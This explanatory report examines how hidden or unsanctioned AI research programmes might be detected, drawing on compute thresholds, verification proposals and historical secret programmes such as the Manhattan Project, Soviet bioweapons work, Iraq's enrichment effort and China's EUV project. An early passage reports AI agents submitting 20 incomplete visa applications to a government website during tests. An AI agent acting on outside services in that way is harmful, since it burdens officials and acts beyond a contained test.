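# Hidden and unsanctioned AI research programmes: how they could be detected and what secrecy costs

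## What counts as a hidden or unsanctioned AI programme?

Governments, companies, universities and small independent teams all do research on artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures, regulators, company boards, ethics committees and, where a treaty exists, other states have some right to oversee this research, but they can question, license, inspect or stop only the work they know about. A *hidden programme* is organised research whose existence, scale or purpose is kept from those entitled to oversee it. *Unsanctioned research* goes ahead without an approval, declaration or licence that a law, treaty or institution requires. Research is often both hidden and unsanctioned, but a team can break a rule openly, and a government can keep a lawful project secret.

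Most of the worry is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices developers make, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Outsiders cannot press a company to hold back a model they do not know exists. Even rival developers see little of one another. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It gives the example of its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

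The US government has a similar difficulty. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, explained why his federal task force was considering mandatory reporting for AI developers. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

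### Secret, private, unlawful, or in breach of a treaty

A guarded data centre looks much the same from the outside whatever it is used for. There are four quite different possibilities, and only two involve a violation.

The work may be authorised but classified. The US War Department has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI systems on its classified networks. This is more the use of finished products than research. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan that is closer to research, in which companies would train models on military data inside accredited data centres and their staff would need security clearance for access. The public can't see such work, but whether it counts as a hidden programme depends on whether it is known to the legislators and inspectors who have a right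 to know about it.

A company may also lawfully keep its work private. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first long phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Outsiders know about the delay because Amodei, the company's CEO, chose to announce it, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) reported. Much of what happens before a release is private in this way, including internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Disclosure laws limit what companies can keep private, and how much they do so varies from place to place.

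Medicine offers a simple example of work that breaks a domestic rule. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that US institutional review boards examine research on human subjects in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration does the same for clinical trials. A doctor who tests a drug on patients without the required review is doing unsanctioned research, even if the science is good and she publishes the results openly.

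The last situation is a breach of an international commitment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its member states to declare relevant activities to an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A state that ran a relevant plant without declaring it would be in breach. Any member can call for a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, though Scher notes that no state has ever used this power.

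AI has no counterpart to that last case, because no treaty now caps frontier AI development. The first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by June 2026, and its page on the convention lists one ratification, by the European Union. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. UN talks on a narrower treaty, which would be binding and cover lethal autonomous weapons, have recently suffered a setback, which Goldberg discussed with the UN Foundation's Renata Dwan in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. In the United States, the White House accord that leading US developers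 joined in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break a promise but not a law.

Research is unsanctioned only relative to some rule, so an experiment's status can change even if the laboratory does nothing differently. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw "superintelligent" AI. If Congress passed it, some work that is lawful today would become unsanctioned when the law took effect.

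The rule also determines who has a right to know. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario called the US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Congress could know all about such a project, fund it and supervise it, while China learnt of it only through its spies. Although the project would be secret from China and alarming to it, it would breach no treaty limit on AI development, because none exists.

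### Compute, algorithms and data

Three inputs drive progress in AI. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Algorithms are the methods for building a model and making it learn. Data is the material it learns from, such as text, computer code or practice tasks. To some extent, one input can substitute for another. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability, and better data can also make a model more capable. Scher concludes that a halt which controlled only compute would not fully stop progress, because algorithms and data would continue to improve.

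Some inputs are much more visible than others. In Scher's assessment, only chips and the data centres that house them have a notable physical footprint. An algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge that a researcher can remember and take to a new employer, and data can cross a border without passing through customs. This is why so much of the literature on detection is about chips, even where the rule in question is about research.

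Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers by a computer. Total FLOP gives the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) gives the speed of the machine. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Proposals for regulation often set a compute threshold above which a developer must declare an activity, accept monitoring or stop.

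Proposals differ widely on how much compute would make a training run illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include figures. The thresholds for a ban in those four range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a factor of a thousand. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be illegal under two of them and allowed with a licence under the other two.

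Chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, one H100-equivalent being the AI computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Electrical power comes in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW:

10 MW ÷ 10,000 chips = 10,000,000 watts ÷ 10,000 chips = 1,000 watts, or 1 kilowatt, per chip.

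At that rate 100 chips draw 0.1 MW and 100,000 draw 100 MW. If a site's cooling equipment or power supply suggests that it draws 50 MW, an analyst can guess that it holds roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. This is only a rough guide, since newer chips can do considerably more computing per watt. An analyst can also tell little from power draw about what the computing is for. Wasil and colleagues think that a good measurement of the energy reaching a data centre would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP it performs, but they expect such coarse figures to reveal only large violations.

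### Who might do it, and what they would need

Scher has three kinds of actor in mind, and they need the inputs in very different proportions.

One kind is a covert state project, like a secret Manhattan Project for AI. It would be highly competent at security and might have its own secret data centres, and the authorities responsible for checking might not know it exists. It would need a lot of compute to train a frontier model. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that frontier training took many thousands of advanced chips, and they judged that AI projects were probably quite visible to other states while that remained true. Algorithms and data would be less of an obstacle, because a capable state can use published work, employ its own researchers or steal from companies whose security, in Scher's view, is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced government. Chips are harder to hide because someone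 has to buy, house, power and cool them, and each step leaves traces, though physical detection becomes much less reliable as sites get smaller.

Established developers pose a different problem because they already have all three inputs. Scher's examples are OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, all of which he describes as known to the authorities, highly competent and generally law-abiding. Such a company's data centres may be on public record, but a satellite photograph can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers' requests or running a forbidden experiment. The useful evidence is in code, experiment logs and employees' memories, and inspectors can get most of it only with the company's cooperation or through legal compulsion.

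Scher's remaining category covers rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, some of them perhaps ideologically motivated. He expects them to advance slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a wholly new approach, if they advance at all. They mostly need ideas, and testing an idea can take little computing power. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. By the conversion above, 8 H100-equivalents use 8 kilowatts, about as much as three or four electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

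That finding concerns only the computing needed to invent a method, and training a frontier model with the method takes vastly more. Practitioners also report that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, and Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues in which the benefit of several of the most important innovations depended on the scale of training. A small team could therefore make a discovery without being noticed, but it would usually need far more chips to show that the discovery matters at the frontier, which would make it more likely to be detected.

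Hiring can also reveal a hidden programme. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, with a range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. A group of tens of thousands is small enough for governments to notice who is hiring them. This clue may disappear if AI systems come to do most AI research, because a programme would then need few human experts, and compute would be almost the only input left to look for.

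### Checking what an actor declares and finding what it does not

Verification means gathering evidence that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to a rule. The word "justified" matters because a minister's assurance may produce confidence without giving any grounds for it. Researchers differ on what verification covers. Wasil and colleagues define it as the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally with a high chance of success and before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Scher also includes preventive measures, such as keeping powerful models from spreading, reasoning that they too give other parties grounds for confidence.

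Under either definition, there are two tasks. The first is to check what an actor has declared about its data centres, chips and training runs. An inspector can count the chips, read the logs and rerun a sample of the work to see whether the results match. The list of sites is finite, and a refusal to give access is itself informative. The second task is to search for AI work when nobody has declared any. If the search finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the searchers may have missed it.

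Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that limits on frontier development can be designed so that outsiders can verify and independently audit them. This claim is most persuasive for developers that have come forward, because auditors must know whom to audit. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about developers that stay hidden. They divide enforcement into monitoring the chips in known facilities, tracking newly made chips into those facilities, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, which would leave inspectors monitoring only what actors choose to show them.

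A state looks for undeclared sites mainly with national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intercepts that it can use without entering another state's territory. To check a declaration, it generally needs access to the site or special features in the chips. Informants help both with finding undeclared sites and with checking declarations.

Finding a large unexplained data centre would not show which of the four situations it belonged to. Strictly speaking, an *undeclared facility* is a site that a party has not reported even though an agreement requires it to. No such agreement is in force for AI, so a data centre that nobody has announced is not undeclared in this sense. It could belong to a defence ministry acting within national law, or to a company that does not want its competitors to know where it is building.

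A declared data centre can also host an undeclared experiment. A covert group with a promising method but few chips of its own might well want time on a large, declared cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for relevant methods that were not previously known, which could expose such a group when it tries to scale up. The review would not detect a state with a secret data centre big enough for its own training runs.

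## How have governments hidden large scientific programmes, and what exposed them?

No hidden government programme in frontier AI has yet been well documented, so evidence about how one might work has to come from other fields. Four programmes have left enough of a record to be useful: the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, the Soviet germ-weapons programme, Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium before 1991, and a current Chinese effort to build the machines that make advanced chips. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes breached treaties. The American one had the president's authority, but most of Congress knew nothing about it. The Chinese one breaches no treaty and its own government appears to run it, so it is secret from other states rather than from its lawful overseers.

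### The Manhattan Project

In the Manhattan Project, the United States built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, with British and Canadian help. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said the project had cost two billion dollars and employed 125,000 people during peak construction. He also said that over 65,000 people were still operating the plants and that few of the workers knew what they had been producing.

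General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentalisation, giving each participant only the information needed for their own task. A machine operator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could spend the war watching dials without learning that the machine separated one kind of uranium from another. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held meetings at which different groups discussed one another's problems, because the design needed several specialities at once. These meetings helped the work, but they also let any spy who attended learn about much more of the project.

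According to Vincent Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), the US Army's official history, the War Department funded the Manhattan Project from broad budget headings, such as one for expediting production. By early 1944 the sums had become too large to pass without questions, so the secretary of war briefed House leaders in person and asked them to help get the appropriation through. Most other members voted for it without knowing what it would buy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the project, concludes that the project's leaders put avoiding political oversight at home ahead of preventing espionage. The president had approved the project, but it was still a hidden programme because its leaders concealed it from most of Congress, which had a right to oversee the spending.

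For the Manhattan Project, the US Army chose remote land that it could close to outsiders, at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Hanford in Washington state. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, where residents shared a single post office box in Santa Fe. The project's demand for materials was harder to hide. Copper was short, so the Oak Ridge engineers borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind their magnets. The Western Allies also tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore.

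One clue to the project came from physicists' attempts to keep quiet, which began before the project existed. Fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, became public knowledge in January 1939. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade his colleagues to withhold results on neutron release. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but in March 1939 their group at Columbia University found that each fission released about two neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing the papers.

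Szilard's friends then proposed a wider arrangement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had made a discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published its own discovery of the neutrons, would not join. Weart attributes this to Joliot's belief in open science and his team's fear of losing the credit and money for work on nuclear energy. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, or that privately circulated copies would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The attempt failed in the spring of 1939, and self-censorship took more than another year to become fairly complete. By then researchers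 had several important unpublished results, including a way to make plutonium in a reactor and an argument that enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be separated.

A sudden gap in scientific publications can reveal a secret programme. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, wanted his country to resume nuclear research, which it had suspended in 1941 while most physicists did war work. He noticed that American journals carried no new papers on nuclear physics. According to The New York Review of Books, he concluded, rightly, that there must be a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. The inference worked because the field had been so busy that its researchers were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. A similar gap in AI publications would be weaker evidence, since companies already keep many methods secret for commercial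 reasons.

Flerov's letter may not have changed much. It is unclear, according to the New York Review, whether it would have made a difference by itself. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a journal review of the historian's work, credits the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the American and British plans, in early 1942. According to the Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, both scientists and intelligence reports prompted the small weapons programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. Good information did not create urgency, and in September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, was still pleading with Beria for more support. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he passed on what the spies had learnt by suggesting promising lines of research in meetings, and the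 physicists then did the work independently (Carnegie Corporation, 1995).

The spies supplied far more than the journals could have. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists on the project, were the most important, and ideology was a strong motive for both. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the technical material that spies passed to the Soviet Union at about 10,000 pages, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which two spies supplied separately. The Soviets feared disinformation, and the two matching accounts gave them the confidence to copy the design for their first test in 1949. Other spies handed over plant designs for Oak Ridge and a tiny sample of uranium-235. Compartmentalisation limited what most employees could reveal, but it could not do much to limit physicists who needed to understand the design to do their jobs.

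The Manhattan Project stayed secret from some groups for much longer than from others. Soviet intelligence knew of it at least three years before Hiroshima, while American voters learnt of it from Truman's announcement. British and American investigators identified Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy only in 1949, after codebreakers decrypted Soviet cables and matched what they said about a spy with cover names to Fuchs's known movements.

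Five days after Hiroshima, the US government itself released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. One purpose was to set limits on what former employees could discuss, because tens of thousands of people had worked on the project and journalists were already getting details from them. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. Groves had worried most about technical secrets, but his critics thought a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline of a successful programme. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in the espionage study, thinks the critics were "more right than wrong".

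### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, around the time its leaders were expanding their germ weapons programme. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

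Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Its civilian status gave it an innocent reason to need microbiologists and fermentation equipment. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe layers of cover stories, which insiders called legends. Junior staff might hear that their work was medical or defensive, while only people with higher clearance learnt its real purpose. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head from 1988, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the organisation employed more than 30,000 people at its height and the whole programme about 60,000. Historians have no reliable total for the programme's cost.

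Some of the buildings were military, some belonged to real research institutes, and some were factories that could make civilian products. Dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, is hard to identify from its facilities because a photograph of a fermenter, for example, does not show what will be grown in it. The cover deceived other parties to the convention and many Soviet scientists, although American intelligence agencies had suspicions long before they understood the scale of the programme.

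An accident left the clearest physical trace of a hidden programme. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory, but independent scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the Soviet explanation plausible, could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Animals had died further along the same line. That pattern fits airborne spores much better than contaminated meat.

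People who had worked in the programme then supplied details that the outbreak could not. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a visit to France in October 1989. He described a programme far larger than Western governments had assumed. Britain and the United States used his account to press Soviet leaders for access, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991, though their hosts were evasive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed, and Alibek moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

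Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention entered into force. Defectors may exaggerate, and other specialists dispute some of Alibek's technical claims. The programme's existence is much better established, because Yeltsin's admission and the Sverdlovsk evidence also support it. The convention gave nobody a right to visit suspected sites, though an inspector with that right might still have struggled to prove what a vaccine plant was for.

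### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was subject to nuclear inspections. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such an agreement requires a state to declare its nuclear material and where the material is kept. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the facilities and use cameras and seals to check that none goes missing.

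Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that negotiators had not designed the agreements to detect secret facilities. Experts offer several explanations, though Baker notes that they usually cite little evidence. Negotiators may have expected national intelligence agencies to find any secret plant and report it. They may also have thought that most states could not build a complete production chain on their own. Other explanations are that governments would not have accepted far-reaching access and that the IAEA lacked good methods for finding undeclared sites.

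Iraq took advantage of that gap in the 1980s. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the government put scientists to work on enriching uranium under the cover name Petrochemical Project 3. The main method used large magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight, much as the Oak Ridge plant had done. Other countries had given up this method as inefficient, so analysts paid it little attention. The work involved thousands of people, foreign suppliers and probably billions of dollars, though no firm total exists for staff or cost. Some of it went on at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, in buildings next to those that inspectors regularly visited. A production plant at Tarmiya was not on the IAEA's list.

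The inspectors could do their assigned job properly and still miss the programme, because they were comparing Iraq's declared material with its declared accounts and the enrichment work was somewhere else. Suppliers often did not know what their goods were ultimately for, and workers on one part of the programme had little reason to know about the rest.

Military defeat exposed Iraq's enrichment programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA powers in Iraq well beyond its normal ones. In June 1991, following information from a defector, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the programme's large magnet parts away from a military site while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the next month, about ten years after it had begun. Without the war, the work might have gone on longer. Baker recounts that after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq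 even planned to take uranium from a reactor under safeguards. It dropped the plan because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed, not because of inspections.

The IAEA responded first by using powers it already had. It asked for design information earlier and began environmental sampling, in which inspectors swab surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. It also began using satellite images. It then developed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare more than its nuclear material, including:

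- other buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility, which had been the blind spot at Tuwaitha;
- uranium mines and mills;
- factories that make relevant equipment, such as centrifuges;
- nuclear research that does not use nuclear material.

Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. But each state chooses whether to ratify the protocol, so the country where it is most needed can decline. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, while the technology that helps violators develops continuously. Detection improved in this way after Iraq, and again after the exposure of the Pakistani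 engineer A. Q. Khan's illicit supply network.

### China's chip-making machines

The fourth programme is still under way, so outsiders know less about it. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use very short-wavelength light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and makers of the most advanced AI chips depend on them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. It charges around $250 million a machine and says it has never sold one to a customer in China. A working Chinese equivalent would weaken the export controls that the United States and its allies use to limit China's access to advanced chips.

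Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a secret prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said a team completed it in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but it had not made a working chip. Reuters does not name these two people or the other insiders on whom much of the account depends. The Chinese authorities and Huawei, the electronics company that reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond to questions.

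Most of the details about people come from these unnamed sources. They said that former ASML engineers built the prototype and that some recruits worked under false names. One source knew of a recruit whose signing bonus came with an identity card in another name, and a second independently confirmed that recruits received false cards. Huawei reportedly isolates its teams from one another, much as Groves did. It also reportedly restricts phone use for the more sensitive work and has some staff sleep on site during the week. Three people told Reuters that the wider effort involved thousands of engineers.

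The documents are more reliable but show less. Government policy papers that Reuters reviewed listed signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and home-buying subsidies for semiconductor experts from abroad. A state optics institute advertised research grants of up to 4 million yuan on its own website. The team of Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These records establish that China was recruiting people with relevant expertise and working on EUV light sources, but not that a prototype existed in Shenzhen. Nobody has published a figure for the project's total cost.

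The same distinction applies to materials. Unnamed sources said that the builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and sometimes bought through intermediaries that masked the final buyer. Two of the sources also said that the prototype contained restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. Reuters did confirm from listings on an Alibaba auction site that sellers in China had offered older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a less advanced Chinese lithography machine contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. Investigators may be able to trace how such a part reached the machine because it has so few legitimate buyers.

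In September 2026, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*. He gave no timetable and said that China still relied on an older technology for its chips. His statement supports the reports that a Chinese EUV effort exists, but it does not confirm the Shenzhen prototype, the false names or the government's reported goal of working chips by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

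Publicity can also mislead. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, recently displayed a prototype EUV light source that it says uses 90 per cent domestic components. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the prototype's performance falls far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to show the United States that its export controls are futile. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, mentions the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. A government may therefore conceal some parts of a programme and exaggerate others, so an analyst may underestimate the former and overestimate the latter.

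Outsiders learnt of the prototype less than a year after its completion, but Reuters traces the wider programme to a government initiative that was already about six years old. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes one China watcher who called the episode a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Dutch intelligence had warned about the recruitment of Western specialists, and two current ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. However, European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees.

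### How well nuclear verification has worked

Iraq is the best-known failure of nuclear inspections, but it is one case in a record of more than fifty years. Baker reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, earlier and weaker monitoring systems failed, but the strongest system that states widely adopted has no known major failure.

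The IAEA's record is the clearest example of inspectors monitoring declared facilities well but missing secret activity. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Yet Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the safeguards did not alert the IAEA. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and foreign purchases by South Korea. Of the seven states known to have sought nuclear weapons while in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, six were discovered or gave up before they had a bomb. The seventh, North Korea, announced its withdrawal several years before acquiring one.

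The Additional Protocol has a cleaner record, but states have hardly tested it. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. The closest case is Iran, which was applying the protocol when inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found processed uranium particles that it struggled to explain. The IAEA could tell that undeclared activity had taken place but not exactly what it was. Uncertainty can also last a long time in more routine cases. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

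Inspectors rarely find a secret site on their own, because without a tip they may not know where to look. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it looked, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the war. A tip alone proves little to a sceptical government, but the IAEA can investigate it with a credibility that a rival's spies lack. Tips can also come late. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it.

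The agreements on American and Russian missiles are more encouraging. There was one serious alleged violation across the three treaties that had extensive monitoring. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a missile that a 1987 treaty banned, about five years after development had begun. Baker tentatively calls the monitoring adequate, since the missile may not have been recognisable as a violation until later tests. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, too few to give it a large strategic advantage.

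Nuclear tests are easier to catch because an explosion sends waves through the ground. The international monitoring network, designed to have 300 sensors, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The main doubtful case is a possible test in 1979, before the network existed. Hidden AI research produces no comparable signal, so this success is little guide to finding it. Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties, but mainly for rules about training on thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can reliably check.

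### The programmes that nobody found

All these counts have a selection problem. The rate at which governments catch hidden programmes is the number caught divided by the number that existed, but historians know of a programme that governments missed only if it came to light in some other way. Suppose that, besides the seven states known to have sought nuclear weapons within the treaty, three others did so and were never exposed. The detection rate would then be seven out of ten instead of seven out of seven, but the public record would be the same.

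Estimates of how long discovery takes have the same problem, because they leave out programmes that are still secret, some of which may have been hidden for decades. The roughly ten years in Iraq and fourteen in the Soviet case are therefore not typical of secret programmes in general.

Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a well-kept secret, but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain secret. States often want the bomb for deterrence or prestige, and both require others to know about it. A change in leadership or incentives can also lead a government to reveal a secret programme, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa, Brazil and Libya. The first reason may not apply well to AI, because a state or company could use a more capable model to write software, analyse intelligence or speed up its own research without telling anyone that the model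 exists.

Disclosure through archives and participants' accounts depends on political changes that may take decades. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway describes how the end of the Cold War and the Soviet collapse opened archives and allowed participants to speak, giving historians a new way to study the Soviet bomb. The histories of the Soviet germ-weapons programme and Iraq's enrichment work also owe much to the fall or defeat of a government. China has had no comparable opening, which is one reason to treat the Shenzhen account as provisional.

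A short list of known violations can also mean that few states tried to cheat. Allison and Herzog, drawing on the political scientist Vipin Narang, distinguish states that hide a weapons programme from those that race openly for a bomb or use lawful civilian work as cover for developing the ability to build one. A government that expects inspectors to catch it is less likely to try hiding a programme. The Additional Protocol's record may reflect successful deterrence, a lack of determined violators or violations that remain secret. The number of known failures is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

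The exposed programmes at least show where investigators have found evidence. The table lists the main traces by function. Entries for China marked with an asterisk rest on unnamed sources.

| Function | Manhattan Project | Soviet biological weapons | Iraq before 1991 | China's EUV project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Spies among the physicists; thousands of former staff who could talk | Defectors with senior posts | A defector's information | Approaches to ASML staff; former ASML engineers under false names* |
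| Money | Appropriations too large for Congress to pass without questions | No reliable public total | Payments to foreign suppliers | Published bonuses and research grants |
| Sites | Large closed towns and plants | An anthrax outbreak downwind of a military site | Undeclared work beside declared buildings | A prototype filling nearly a factory floor* |
| Materials | Uranium ore purchases; a stolen uranium sample | Anthrax spores | Large magnet parts on lorries | Auctions of old ASML equipment; salvaged and restricted parts* |
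| Communication | Missing journal papers; Soviet cables about the spies | A contaminated-meat story that did not fit the map of victims | Declarations that omitted the enrichment work | Patent filings; isolated teams* |

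## How well does oversight of dual-use research catch small teams?

The state programmes of the last century employed thousands of people, and many of the clues to them came from their size. A team of five or ten people buys little, hires almost nobody and may never interest an intelligence agency. Governments and universities therefore rely mainly on review. Researchers describe their plans to a committee or funder, which can ask for changes or refuse support before the work starts. Biology has an unusually elaborate review system because even a small laboratory can work on organisms that might start an epidemic. The United States has rewritten its version twice since 2024.

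### Which experiments need a review

The review article *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the American rules to papers published in 2012 on experiments that made a deadly but poorly transmissible pathogen spread more easily. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because the altered microbe gains an ability. The U.S. government issued separate policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017, then merged them in 2024 into the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*.

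The 2024 policy put risky research into two categories. Research fell into Category 1 if it met three conditions. It had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin, such as the "select agents" that federal law already controls tightly. Experts had to expect at least one of nine outcomes, such as making the pathogen more transmissible, harder to detect or resistant to treatment. And the institution or the funder had to judge that somebody could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. An experiment on how well a disinfectant kills anthrax bacteria would meet the first condition but not the second.

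Category 2 covered pathogens that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease. It had no fixed list, because an experiment can turn a less dangerous microbe into such a pathogen. It applied to work likely to make one of these pathogens more transmissible or virulent in humans, or better at evading immunity, and to work that recreated an extinct one, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

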